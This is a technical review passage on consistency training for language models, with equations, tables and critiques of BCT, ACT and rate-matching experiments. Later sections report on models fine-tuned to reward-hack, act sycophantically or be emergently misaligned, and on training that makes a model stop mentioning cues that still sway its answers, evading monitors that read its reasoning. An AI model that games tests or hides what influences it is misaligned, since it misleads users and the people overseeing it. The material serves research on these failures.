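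Text classifiers can have the same trade-off. *Balanced Adversarial Training* (Chen, Ji and Evans, 2022) studied models that judge whether one sentence follows from another or whether two sentences are paraphrases. Standard training against input changes that preserve the correct label could make these models more likely to miss small changes that reverse it. The paper adds a contrastive loss intended to protect against both kinds of error.

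### Prompts that differ in one important detail

Small edits to a prompt can have the same effect as the edited pixels.

| Detail | First prompt | Second prompt | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | "Which is a mammal, a whale or a shark?" | "Which is not a mammal, a whale or a shark?" | Whale; shark |
| Unit | "How far does a car go in 30 minutes at 60 km/h?" | "How far does a car go in 30 seconds at 60 km/h?" | 30 km; 0.5 km |
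| Constraint | "Suggest a dessert for six people." | "Suggest a dessert for six people. One of them is allergic to nuts." | Any dessert; one without nuts |

Training on wrapped prompts probably puts user constraints at the greatest risk. A sentence about an allergy can appear in the same place as "I think the answer is B", so a model that has learned to ignore added remarks may ignore both.

If the training data contain pairs like the first two, a simple count gives the minimum cost. Suppose that in a fraction $q$ of the pairs, no answer is correct for both prompts. A fully invariant model gives both prompts the same distribution $p$ over answers. If the correct answers are $y_1$ and $y_2$, the model's two error probabilities add up to

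$$\big(1-p(y_1)\big)+\big(1-p(y_2)\big)=2-\big(p(y_1)+p(y_2)\big)\ge 1$$

because two different answers cannot have a total probability above 1. The average error on such a pair is therefore at least one half. Even if the model makes no errors on the other pairs, its average error over all of them is at least $q/2$. With 10% faulty pairs, it is at least 5%.

Training can still be worthwhile if it removes more errors than it adds. Suppose the untrained model makes only one kind of error, which is to get the wrapped prompt wrong in a fraction $s$ of the equivalent pairs. Its average error is then $(1-q)s/2$ before training and at least $q/2$ once it is fully invariant, so training can help only if

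$$s>\frac{q}{1-q}$$

With 5% faulty pairs, the threshold is 5.3%. A model that fails on 30% of equivalent pairs could reduce its average error from 14.3% to 2.5%, but for a model that fails on only 2%, the error would rise from about 1% to at least 2.5%. A more consistent model therefore needs training data with fewer faulty pairs. For example, reviewers disputed 7.6% of Faghih and colleagues' paraphrase pairs for school mathematics, while GPT-4.1 was inconsistent on only 3.1% of the problems. Not every disputed pair needs different answers, but a model as consistent as GPT-4.1 might gain nothing from training on the unfiltered set.

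The $q/2$ bound assumes complete invariance, and a real model may learn to treat some faulty pairs as exceptions. The bound also doesn't cover the dessert example, because a fruit salad suits both prompts. A model could avoid errors by never suggesting nuts to anyone. But BCT takes its target from the clean prompt, and that target might be a walnut cake. When the target is fixed this way, the errors mainly affect users who supplied the extra information.

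### A limit on matching internal states

Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, proved a related limit for internal states. In domain adaptation, a classifier learns from labelled examples in one collection, the source, and has to work on another, the target, for which it has no labels. A common method trains the network until its internal representations have the same distribution for both collections. For yes-or-no labels, the error rates $\varepsilon_S$ and $\varepsilon_T$ on the two collections satisfy

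$$\varepsilon_S+\varepsilon_T\ \ge\ \tfrac12\Big(d_{JS}(Y_S,Y_T)-d_{JS}(Z_S,Z_T)\Big)^2$$

as long as the first distance is at least as large as the second. $Y$ stands for the distribution of correct labels and $Z$ for the distribution of representations. The distance $d_{JS}$ is the square root of the Jensen–Shannon divergence, here with base-2 logarithms, so that its maximum is 1.

Suppose "yes" is correct for 50% of a set of clean prompts and 90% of a set of prompts with an added sentence. The distance between the label distributions is about 0.38. If the representations have the same distribution on both sets, this distance implies that the two error rates add up to at least 0.07. Counting answers directly gives a much higher minimum. The model must answer "yes" on the same share $r$ of each set, so its error rates are at least $|0.5-r|$ and $|0.9-r|$, which add up to at least 0.4.

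The theorem is relevant when a developer matches two whole groups of prompts that call for different mixes of responses, such as all role-play prompts and all direct requests. It is not an argument against matching real paraphrases. Equivalent prompts have the same correct answers, so their label distributions are the same and the bound is zero.

Matching can also cause errors when the bound is zero. Zhao and colleagues give an example in which two collections have the same share of each label, but matching their representations pairs every point with one that has the opposite label. Every classifier's error rates on the two collections then add up to 1, although the theorem only requires the sum to be at least 0. The same can happen with a set of yes-or-no questions and their negations. If half of the answers in each set are "yes", the label distributions agree, but a model that treats each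 question like its negation gets one of the two wrong. Counting pairs reveals the problem, because $q$ is 1 and the average error is at least one half.

The theorem is also of little use for states that are close but not identical. Jensen–Shannon distance depends on how much two distributions overlap, so it can be at its maximum even when every state lies very near its partner. Nikolaou and colleagues proved that different prompts almost surely have different last-token states, so two sets with no prompts in common would have no overlap at that position. The theorem's condition then fails unless the label distributions also have no overlap. ACT therefore isn't strictly subject to this limit, although later layers may still be unable to separate states that ACT has brought very close together.

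In Zhao and colleagues' experiments with three datasets of digits, accuracy on the target domain rose within the first ten iterations and then slowly fell, while accuracy on the source domain kept improving. A follow-up, *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020), instead matches representations within each class. For prompts, this means matching representations only between prompts with the same correct response.

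### A question with two readings

The correct response can depend on wording in ways that are easy to miss. For example, a paraphrase check would probably accept "I'm going to Georgia on holiday. What's the capital?" and "I'm going to Georgia on vacation. What's the capital?" as equivalent. But "holiday" suggests a British user, who is more likely to mean the country (capital Tbilisi), while "vacation" suggests an American, who is more likely to mean the US state (capital Atlanta).

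Suppose 80% of the users who write "holiday" mean the country, compared with 30% of those who write "vacation", and that the model's answers have the same proportions. *Self-Improvement of Language Models by Post-Training on Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) gives a useful definition of those proportions. The probability of an answer $a$ is the total probability of all responses $y$ that lead to it:

$$P(a\mid x)=\sum_{y:\,A(y)=a}\pi(y\mid x)$$

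Here $A(y)$ is the final answer in a response. The majority answer is the one with the highest total probability, which is Tbilisi for the "holiday" wording, at 0.8. The table shows what happens if a developer makes "holiday" the canonical wording and trains the model to respond to "vacation" in the same way.

| Training target | Answers to the "vacation" wording | Users who get the capital they meant |
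|---|---|---|
| None | Tbilisi 30%, Atlanta 70% | 58% |
| Full distribution | Tbilisi 80%, Atlanta 20% | 38% |
| One sampled answer, memorised | Always Tbilisi, or always Atlanta | 30% or 70% |
| Majority answer | Always Tbilisi | 30% |
| Clarifying question | "Do you mean the country or the US state?" | Nearly 100%, after another message |

Copying the full distribution lowers the share of satisfied users from 58% to 38%, because the model favours the wrong reading. Repeated samples still disagree, though, which is a sign of the ambiguity. Copying the majority answer satisfies the fewest users and also hides the ambiguity, because the model always says Tbilisi. Copying a single sampled answer has an 80% chance of producing the same result, but over many similar questions it approximates copying the full distribution.

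A clarifying question works for both wordings, so a consistent response can be a good one here. If a right answer is worth 1, a wrong one is worth 0, and an extra message subtracts $c$ from that value, asking is better than guessing when $c$ is less than the probability that the most likely reading is wrong. That probability is 0.2 for "holiday" and 0.3 for "vacation", so if $c$ is 0.25, the model should ask only the users who wrote "vacation".

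For this question, naming both capitals would be quicker than asking the user which one they mean. But to book a flight, the model has to act on one reading of the request. If the model books without asking when given the canonical wording, BCT trains it to do the same for the other wording, even if it would previously have asked. The sycophancy tests of Irpan and colleagues and Gautam and colleagues can't detect this because they use multiple-choice questions, which don't let the model ask for clarification.

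### Confidence and variety after agreement training

Disagreement between samples can also warn that an answer is unreliable. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly in every sample. On the other 40, its samples split six to four, and the majority answer is right half the time. A user who trusts only unanimous answers gets 60 answers, all correct. If training makes the model give its majority answer every time, its majority-vote accuracy stays at 80%, but all 100 answers look equally certain, so the user can no longer separate the 60 reliable answers from the other 40.

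This signal is useful in practice. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) ran AI agents several times on the same questions. Taking the majority answer of three runs improved accuracy by at most two percentage points. Answering only when all three runs agreed improved it by 6 to 14 points for three of the four models, while still answering 54 to 62% of the questions.

Agreement is an imperfect guide to correctness even without consistency training. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that when at least 80% of GPT-4.1's samples agreed on an answer to a question from GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the answer was wrong 48% of the time. Models trained to reason may agree on wrong answers more often because, according to *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026), reasoning concentrates a model's errors on fewer wrong answers, which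 makes voting less useful. Reasoning also makes the model wrong less often, which shrinks the set of problems where this matters by a factor of 2.7.

Some experiments have trained models directly to agree with themselves. *From the Inside Out* (2026) trained Qwen2.5 7B on competition mathematics problems, using the model's own majority answer as the target. The share of samples that gave the majority answer rose much faster than in a run trained on the correct answers, but without a matching improvement in accuracy. Agreement therefore became weaker evidence of correctness, which is a loss of calibration.

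*Learning from Consensus and Disagreement* (2026) found that a model's accuracy collapsed when it trained only on its own consensus answers. Adding a loss that contrasts these answers with the minority responses slowed the decline without using ground-truth answers, so the minority responses evidently contain information useful for training. Both papers show a risk of using agreement as the target. However, they studied repeated samples for one prompt, so they don't measure what BCT or ACT does across prompt variants.

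The closest evidence on prompt variants comes from translation. *Cross-lingual Self-Consistency for Multilingual Reasoning with Language Models* (2026) trained models to agree across languages and reports that the training "steadily regularized" their entropy, which presumably means that it fell. The trained models also needed fewer samples to come close to their best majority-vote accuracy. Both results suggest that the models' answers became less varied, which helps with math problems that have one right answer but could hurt when a user asks for names or story ideas.

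Irpan and colleagues only speculate that BCT, by training on specific output tokens, encourages lower-entropy responses, which might explain Gemini's uniform refusals. In theory, sampling the targets at a temperature of 1 avoids this loss of entropy. Jailbreak training is a special case because the researchers kept only pairs in which the clean response was a refusal.

### Evidence on general ability

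General benchmark scores usually change little after consistency training, but the reporting is weaker than it first appears. Gautam and colleagues write that every trained model stayed within 0.02% of its original performance on MMLU and MT-Bench. The appendix they cite gives results for three other tests: GSM8K, HellaSwag (common-sense completion) and TruthfulQA (common misconceptions). With 500 questions from each, the average score changed by between −1.3 and +0.6 percentage points, which could easily be noise.

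In a separate table, MMLU scores for three models changed by between −0.9 and +1.6 points after training with a single method. The published 0.02% may therefore be a mistake for a proportion of 0.02, or two percentage points. Even two points would not cover every experiment, because Llama 3.1 8B lost almost nine points on MMLU when Gautam and colleagues trained it with ACT against prefill attacks.

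In the appendix, both Gemma models have exactly the same average score, to three decimal places, before training and after all eight training runs. This is suspicious because even harmless training normally changes a few answers, and Gemma 3 4B's MMLU score did shift slightly in the other table. The evaluation may have used the untrained weights for these two models. The scores for Llama and Qwen are better evidence that the training did little general damage.

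In the experiments of Irpan and colleagues, sycophancy training changed MMLU scores only slightly, but jailbreak training may have lowered the score of the strongest model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, by more. That model scored 85.4% after BCT on jailbreaks, while the untrained model scored 90.3% in the sycophancy experiments. If both figures come from the same version of the test, BCT lowered the score by almost five points. The two Gemma 3 models showed no drop on the same comparison.

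An unchanged MMLU score is weak evidence that a model still attends to details. If 4% of the questions depend on a word such as "not", and the model starts to get a quarter of those wrong, its score falls by only one point. Irpan and colleagues warn that consistency training could teach models to ignore too much, and that the loss of attention to detail might be worse than their data suggest. They tested instruction-following mainly by checking whether the model answered harmless requests, without judging the quality of the answers. A recipe containing walnuts could therefore pass even if the user had asked for one without nuts.

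### What happened to harmless personas

The persona experiments of Gautam and colleagues come closer to testing for lost distinctions, because 20 of the 44 figures were benign and a model could safely imitate them. A judge scored the alignment of the models' answers to two questions about power on a scale from 0 to 100. The table compares the four methods after training on facts about Hitler alone.

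| Training | Harmful: adopts identity | Harmful: alignment | Benign: adopts identity | Benign: alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93% | 11 | 97% | 90 |
| BCT | 0% | 100 | 0% | 100 |
| MLPCT | 0% | 100 | 0% | 60 |
| AttCT | 49% | 49 | 52% | 98 |
| ACT | 39% | 69 | 49% | 96 |

MLPCT, which matches MLP activations, lowered the alignment score for benign figures from 90 to 60. Gautam and colleagues conclude that the model lost its ability to engage constructively with biographical context. The drop is evidence of a side effect, but two questions about power are a poor measure of constructive engagement. The model can't have simply ignored the biographical facts, because harmful and benign figures received different scores. Every benign figure scored exactly 60, which suggests that the model gave nearly the same answers for all of them. Reading those answers would be the best way to find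 out what went wrong.

BCT produced perfect alignment scores, but it stopped the model from adopting benign identities as well as harmful ones. Gautam and colleagues count this as a success that preserves the distinction between the two groups. That is reasonable if the facts about a person in the prompt are incidental, but if a teacher supplies facts about Marie Curie so that pupils can interview her, refusing the role is a failure. The test includes no explicit requests to play a role, so we can't tell from it whether such requests would still work after BCT.

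AttCT and ACT kept about half of the benign identities, but also a large share of the harmful ones. In Gautam and colleagues' results, AttCT narrowed the gap in alignment between benign and harmful figures from 79 points to 49, because the harmful figures improved more, although they write that the gap widened. The training data contained no persona that the model was supposed to adopt, so none of the four methods taught it to adopt benign identities while rejecting harmful ones.

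### Tests for lost sensitivity

Pres and colleagues don't recommend making models perfectly consistent, and they call it an open empirical question when consistency becomes harmful rigidity. Answering it requires minimal pairs, which are prompts that differ in one detail and need different answers. A fully invariant model gives both prompts the same answer, so it can get half of the individual prompts right but never both prompts in a pair. The best score is therefore the share of pairs in which both answers are correct.

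*Language-Guided Invariance Probing of Vision-Language Models* (2025) combines both kinds of test for models that score how well a caption fits an image. Let $s(I,c)$ be the score for image $I$ and caption $c$. The two main measures are

$$E_{\text{inv}}=\mathbb{E}\,\big|s(I,c)-s(I,c')\big|,\qquad PR=\Pr\big[s(I,c)>s(I,c^\dagger)\big]$$

where $c'$ is a paraphrase and $c^\dagger$ is a caption with the wrong object, colour or number. A good model has a low $E_{\text{inv}}$ and a $PR$ close to 1. If a model gives every caption the same score, $E_{\text{inv}}$ is a perfect 0, but $PR$ is also 0. For a language model, the score could be the log probability of a fixed answer, such as "whale", under each version of the prompt.

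Some changes to a prompt should make the model decline to answer. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) modifies school mathematics problems to create both harmless variants and versions that no longer have an answer. The stronger models handled harmless surface changes well, but every model got worse under some kind of change. A model trained to ignore differences between versions might give the old answer to a problem that no longer contains enough information, so the paper's test is useful to run before and after consistency training.

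The general tests need some additions that resemble the training data:

- **Relevant remarks in the trained position.** If the wrapper was "I think the answer is B", test "I think the deadline is Friday" before a request for a work plan.
- **Questions about the cue.** After "I think the answer is B", ask which answer the user suggested. A correct reply shows that the model can still use the information when it matters.
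- **Correct suggestions and corrections.** Give the model good evidence that its first answer was wrong and check whether it changes its mind.
- **Ambiguous requests.** Compare the spread of answers with what people say they would mean by each wording, and record how often the model asks for clarification.

Researchers should run these tests on the model before consistency training and on a control given the same amount of ordinary fine-tuning. With 500 minimal pairs, a fall from 90% to 85% would be a little more than twice the standard error of the difference, even if the two models were tested on different pairs. Testing both on the same pairs would make the comparison more precise.

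If a model fails on minimal pairs, a simple classifier in the spirit of Jacobsen and colleagues' second classifier can help find where the model loses the detail that separates the two prompts. Researchers could train it on the model's internal states to tell prompts with the detail from prompts without it, then test it on new pairs. If it succeeds at a late layer, the information is still there and the model is not using it. If it succeeds at earlier layers but fails at the late one, the detail has probably disappeared along the way or become too faint for a simple classifier to find.

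The same minimal pairs can go into the training data, with each prompt's correct response as its target. For ACT, the target could be the model's state on each prompt before this training, provided the model already distinguishes the two prompts. The training would then include examples of differences to keep as well as differences to ignore. Researchers would have to reserve other kinds of detail for testing, because a model trained on negations and units may still miss an allergy.

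## Consistently wrong answers and unmentioned influences

BCT and ACT take their targets from the model's own behaviour on the clean prompt, so the result can only be as good as that behaviour. Let $c$ be how often a fault occurs on clean prompts and $w$ how often it occurs on wrapped ones. If training makes the model treat wrapped prompts exactly as it treated clean ones, the fault rate on wrapped prompts changes by

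$$\Delta = c - w$$

Suppose a model answers 2% of harmful requests when users ask directly and 60% when they add a role-play frame. Training the model to treat both kinds of request alike, with the direct ones as the target, lowers the framed rate from 60% to 2%, an improvement of 58 percentage points. If a model answers 40% of direct requests and 25% of framed ones, the same training makes the framed rate 15 points worse.

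Irpan and colleagues acknowledge that consistency training can make a model consistently unsafe. In their jailbreak experiments, they avoided this by training only on requests that the model refused when they came without a jailbreak. Refusals are easy to recognise, but filtering out wrong factual answers requires an answer key, and a developer who has one can train on the correct answers directly.

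### Correct suggestions and wrong majorities

When a model is wrong on the clean prompt, a user's suggestion may be the only thing that would correct it. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, trained Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B with four consistency methods. They tested the models on questions they got wrong without help, suggesting either the correct answer or another wrong one. Before training, the models followed both kinds of suggestion more than half the time. Afterwards they followed both far less, and the two rates fell by nearly the same amount. Depending on the method, the rate for correct suggestions fell between 2 points less and 7 points more than the rate for wrong ones.

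The training data included correct suggestions on 239 of 1,213 questions. But BCT trained the model to give its own clean answer, which contradicted the correct suggestion on 144 of those questions for Gemma and 114 for Llama. When Gupta and colleagues made the targets depend on whether the suggestion was right, BCT mostly just became less effective against wrong suggestions. This is unsurprising, because the suggestions came without reasons and the model could judge them only by its own knowledge. Most sycophancy tests contain only wrong suggestions, so they don't detect when training makes a model reject correct ones.

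BCT with sampled targets reproduces an error at its original rate. Rewarding agreement with the model's current majority answer, as test-time reinforcement learning does, makes the error more common. Suppose a model gives the wrong answer B a probability of 0.50, the correct answer C 0.40, and A and D 0.05 each. If B earns a reward of 1 and the others earn 0, the expected update is proportional to +0.25 for B's logit and −0.20 for C's, which increases B's lead in the next round. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this feedback loop and reports that wrong majorities become much more common as questions get harder.

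Two obvious remedies don't solve the problem. The first adds a term that keeps the answers varied. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026) proves that if such a term treats all answers alike, it can keep C among the samples but can't move it ahead of B. The second gives confident answers more weight in the vote. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* compared weighted voting with plain voting in 280 combinations of method, dataset and model, and found no reliable improvement in any.

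### Models trained to misbehave

Africa and Mani, of the UK AI Security Institute, tested what happens when the model is faulty from the start. They fine-tuned copies of seven open models, each to show one of four faults. For each fault, they trained five models of 7 to 20 billion parameters with five random seeds each and two 70-billion-parameter models with one seed each, which gave 108 faulty models.

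| Fault | Fine-tuning data | What the test counts | Average rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | About 1,000 examples of gaming low-stakes tasks | Cheating, such as writing a program that only passes the known tests | 76% |
| Emergent misalignment | Risky financial advice | Harmful answers to open questions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world | 18% |
| Spurious correlation | Restaurant reviews in which the word "ambiance" goes with a good rating | Ratings that follow the word when the review doesn't | 40% |
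| Sycophancy | About 20 problems in which the model confirms a user's correct answer | Confirming a wrong answer | 78% |

They then applied seven consistency methods: ACT, BCT, and five label-generation methods that fine-tune the faulty model on its own selected or revised responses. The first picks the response with the highest average log probability under the model. The second uses a separate model to choose among responses from three decoding procedures. The third keeps a response only if it agrees with the model's answer in another format. The fourth has the model improve its draft, and the fifth has it score its own answer.

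As a control, Africa and Mani fine-tuned models on a single greedy response to each prompt, with no selection or revision. The table shows the average change in each fault, in percentage points, for models of up to 20 billion parameters.

| Fault | ACT | BCT | Label generation | Self-training control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | −55.2 | −48.5 | −9.1 | −7.1 |
| Emergent misalignment | −17.2 | −17.5 | −1.8 | −0.8 |
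| Spurious correlation | +9.5 | −13.2 | −0.3 | +1.2 |
| Sycophancy | +18.8 | +10.0 | +4.2 | −0.7 |

ACT and BCT greatly reduced reward hacking and emergent misalignment in almost every run. ACT failed to reduce sycophancy in 18 of 20 runs. Sycophancy rose with BCT, but not by a statistically significant amount. Neither method had a statistically significant effect on spurious correlations. Africa and Mani report 602 runs in total, but their significance tests cover 682, apparently because the total includes only 80 runs for ACT and BCT combined, when each had 80.

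The large effects of ACT and BCT may partly reflect damage to the models. After training, they averaged 28% and 26% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%. The label-generation models scored about 52% in one table but much lower in another, so the size of the loss is uncertain. A badly damaged model would do less reward hacking because it can't write a program that passes any tests. In the sycophancy test, the judge had to mark every reply, even a meaningless one, as either agreeing with the user or correcting the user.

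The implementation also differed from the usual one. According to the appendix, BCT matched next-token probabilities over the shared ending of the two sequences and did not use a sampled response as the target. ACT compared states over the same tokens. In both published example pairs, the clean and wrapped prompts end in different words, so unless the sequences also included responses, the training could compare little more than the closing chat markers.

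### Stable and brittle faults

Africa and Mani propose that consistency training strengthens a fault that stays the same across samples and prompts, and weakens one that varies. If six of ten responses to a programming task cheat in six different ways and the other four give the same honest solution, the honest solution is the most common response, even though most responses cheat. But if eight of ten replies to a user's wrong answer agree with it, agreement is the most common response.

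For evidence, they compared how an 8B and a 70B model responded to identical prompts. The KL divergence between the two models was about ten times higher for reward hacking than for sycophancy. Sycophantic replies also followed a fixed pattern of approval and praise, while reward hacks varied widely. This supports the idea only indirectly, because a difference between two models isn't the same as one model's instability across prompts. Programming tasks also allow many more responses than checking a greatest common divisor does.

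Part of the pattern reversed in the 70B models. Label generation reduced reward hacking in none of ten runs and raised it by 23 points on average, while emergent misalignment fell in all ten. Africa and Mani suggest that larger models cheat more coherently, which would make reward hacking a stable fault at that size. That is possible, but they proposed this after seeing the result. A proper test would measure each fault's stability first and then predict whether training will increase or reduce the fault.

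They also derived a more precise condition for methods that choose the highest-scoring of $k$ responses. Let $\eta(s)$ be the probability that a response with score $s$ is faulty. Selection makes the fault more common if $\eta$ rises with the score and rarer if it falls. For example, suppose half of all responses are faulty and every faulty response outscores every good one. The highest-scoring of three is then faulty unless all three are good, so the fault rate rises to $1 - 0.5^3$, or 87.5%. If scores are unrelated to the fault, the rate stays at 50%.

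In most measurements, $\eta$ varied by less than ten points between low and high scores. Training on one response per prompt also reduced reward hacking about as much as choosing among up to 16. Africa and Mani conclude that selection matters less than the overall difference between the new training responses and the model's usual output. The self-training control supports this for reward hacking and emergent misalignment, since both fell without any selection.

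For sycophancy they reach the opposite conclusion, that selection or revision causes the rise, because the control showed no rise. That conclusion is hard to reconcile with the flat curves, which they also found for sycophancy. The comparison with the control is also weak, because only one of the five label-generation methods raised sycophancy significantly more than the control did.

The rise came mainly from the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, where label generation raised sycophancy by 19.8 points. In the instruction-tuned version, it lowered sycophancy by 0.2 points. Africa and Mani infer that instruction tuning protects against the effect. But the published averages imply a rise of only about 0.3 points for the other three models of up to 20 billion parameters, and at least two of those were also base models. The difference may therefore be specific to Llama.

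Another of their measures makes the effect look more widespread than it was. Across all seven methods, sycophancy fell in only 25% of runs, but the other 75% include any runs where it didn't change. For example, it couldn't rise in a model that already agreed with every wrong answer.

These results don't contradict the reductions in sycophancy that Irpan and colleagues found with ACT and BCT. In ordinary models, clean responses are usually not sycophantic, so $c$ is low and training lowers the wrapped rate towards it. Africa and Mani attribute their result to their models' clean responses, which often contained the fault already. This explanation follows from the formula but fits their published example poorly. The clean prompt in that example only asks for the greatest common divisor of 56 and 21, so it contains no user claim to agree with, and a correct solution would be a good target.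 The short shared endings or the damage to the models may explain the result better.

Africa and Mani recommend correcting stable faults such as sycophancy before consistency training and retesting the model afterwards. This is sensible even if their theory is wrong, because the direction of the effect differed between faults and between model sizes.

### Why a model may stop mentioning a cue

BCT can make a model less open about what influenced it, even when the clean response used as the target is correct. The clean prompt doesn't contain the user's suggestion, so the target never mentions it, and training discourages the model from writing statements such as "The user thinks it's B". If training removed all of the suggestion's influence, the model would have nothing to mention. Obfuscation occurs when the mentions disappear faster than the influence.

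Suppose a suggestion changes a model's answers to 40 of 100 questions, and the model mentions the suggestion in 20 of those responses. After training, the suggestion changes 20 answers, and the model mentions it in two. The model is less sycophantic, but the number of answers with an unmentioned influence has only fallen from 20 to 18. Someone who reads the model's reasoning to find influenced answers now catches a tenth of them instead of half.

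Imran and colleagues measured the verbalisation rate in the experiment where they trained Llama 3.1 8B and GPT OSS 20B on arguments for a wrong option. Among responses where adding the cue had switched the answer to the suggested option, this is the share with any text that wouldn't make sense without the cue. BCT substantially lowered the rate in both models, for the trained cue and on average for five other cues. The rate stayed close to the original in a control that used the clean prompt on both sides of each pair, so fine-tuning alone doesn't explain the drop.

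Some switches happen by chance, because each answer is a single sample. If training removes most of a cue's influence, a larger share of the remaining switches will be chance ones, where the model has no influence to report. The verbalisation rate could then fall without any obfuscation. This can't explain the whole result, because BCT lowered GPT OSS's verbalisation on the other cues even though its average switching on them stayed roughly unchanged.

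The measure also counts indirect references to the cue. A monitor that doesn't know what to look for would miss some of these, so the rates probably overstate how often such a monitor would notice the influence, both before and after training.

Imran and colleagues expect ACT to discourage mentions of the cue too, because it trains the model to compute states as if the cue were absent. They didn't test this. ACT doesn't directly constrain the states at the cue's own tokens, so the model could still use them to mention the cue.

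Gupta and colleagues tested whether cues still influenced the trained model through a few attention heads that earlier work had identified as carrying cues to the answer. Replacing those heads' activations with their values on the clean prompt corrected 60 to 91% of the cue-induced errors that remained after training, while random heads in the same layers corrected at most 12%. So the model still used these heads to carry cues after consistency training. This could matter when a cue appears in a new place. Every suggestion in training came before the question, and when the suggestion came at the end of the prompt, ACT and AttCT removed less than a tenth of its effect.

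### Matching the rate of an answer

Imran and colleagues designed rate matching consistency training to reduce a cue's influence without telling the model what to write. It samples $N$ responses to each prompt $x$ and checks each response $y_i$ for one property, such as whether its final answer is the suggested option. $T(x,y_i)$ is 1 if it has the property and 0 if it doesn't. The rate and the reward are

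$$p_x=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}T(x,y_i), \qquad r_{x,i}=-(p_x-p_{\text{ref}})\big(T(x,y_i)-p_x\big)$$

where $p_{\text{ref}}$ is the rate on the clean prompt. Suppose the model picks the suggested option in 40% of responses to the wrapped prompt and 5% of responses to the clean one. The rewards are

$$-(0.40-0.05)(1-0.40)=-0.21 \quad\text{and}\quad -(0.40-0.05)(0-0.40)=+0.14$$

A response that follows the cue receives a reward of −0.21, and any other receives +0.14. The rewards average zero over all the samples, so training shifts probability from responses that follow the cue to those that don't. If the wrapped rate fell below 5%, the signs would reverse, which keeps the model from learning to avoid whatever the user suggests.

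The reward also shrinks as the two rates approach each other. With a reference rate of 0.39 instead of 0.05, the rewards would be only −0.006 and +0.004. But Imran and colleagues train with GRPO, which usually divides by the standard deviation, and this would cancel the size of the gap and leave only its sign. With 128 samples, a rate of 0.40 has a standard error of about 0.04, so the sign of such a small gap would be mostly noise.

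Responses with the same final answer earn the same reward, whether or not they mention the cue. But the method can indirectly discourage mentioning the cue if responses that follow it mention it more often than those that don't. In the example above, suppose 80% of the cue-following responses mention the cue and 30% of the others do. Responses that mention it then earn −0.084 on average, and those that don't earn +0.084. If both groups mentioned the cue equally often, both averages would be zero.

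Imran and colleagues used rate matching to train on 64 questions, sampling 128 responses to each question under each of the two prompts, or 16,384 in total. BCT used a quarter as many training responses, 4,096, split evenly between pairs and general instruction examples. In earlier trials, BCT had needed at least 2,000 pairs to reduce switching significantly. Rate matching therefore needs far fewer questions but more computing.

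Both methods significantly reduced switching on the trained cue, and BCT reduced it more. On the other cues, rate matching reduced switching as much as BCT did on Llama and more on GPT OSS. Rate matching significantly lowered verbalisation only for GPT OSS on the trained cue, and it raised that model's average on the other cues. A link between mentioning the argument and following it could explain the drop, though Imran and colleagues didn't test this. When they added misleading worked examples to the training, rate matching lowered verbalisation somewhat, but much less than BCT did.

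Rate matching also avoids the need for a canonical prompt. With several paraphrases, $p_{\text{ref}}$ can be their average rate, so that training moves each paraphrase's rate towards the average. For a question with four options, the method can apply the reward to each option's rate and add the results, which matches the whole distribution of answers. Both extensions are still only proposals.

Matching rates allows a shortcut. A model that always answers D never picks a suggested B, with or without the suggestion, so the gap is zero. Gupta and colleagues found that Gemma 2 2B partly did this after rate matching, answering D on 54% of questions when there was no suggestion. Rate matching had carried over to new cues better than the other methods, but most of its lead over BCT disappeared once they accounted for this preference. On Llama, it kept a clear lead.

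Imran and colleagues describe an optional extra reward that could help. It holds each rate on the clean prompt near its value before training:

$$r^{\text{anchor}}_{x,i}=-(p_x-p_x^{(0)})\big(T(x,y_i)-p_x\big)$$

If the clean rate of a suggested D rose from 0.25 to 0.54, each D would receive about −0.13 and each other answer about +0.16. They left this term out because they expected the clean rates to change only if the model's answers to clean prompts shifted overall. Gemma's preference for D is such a shift.
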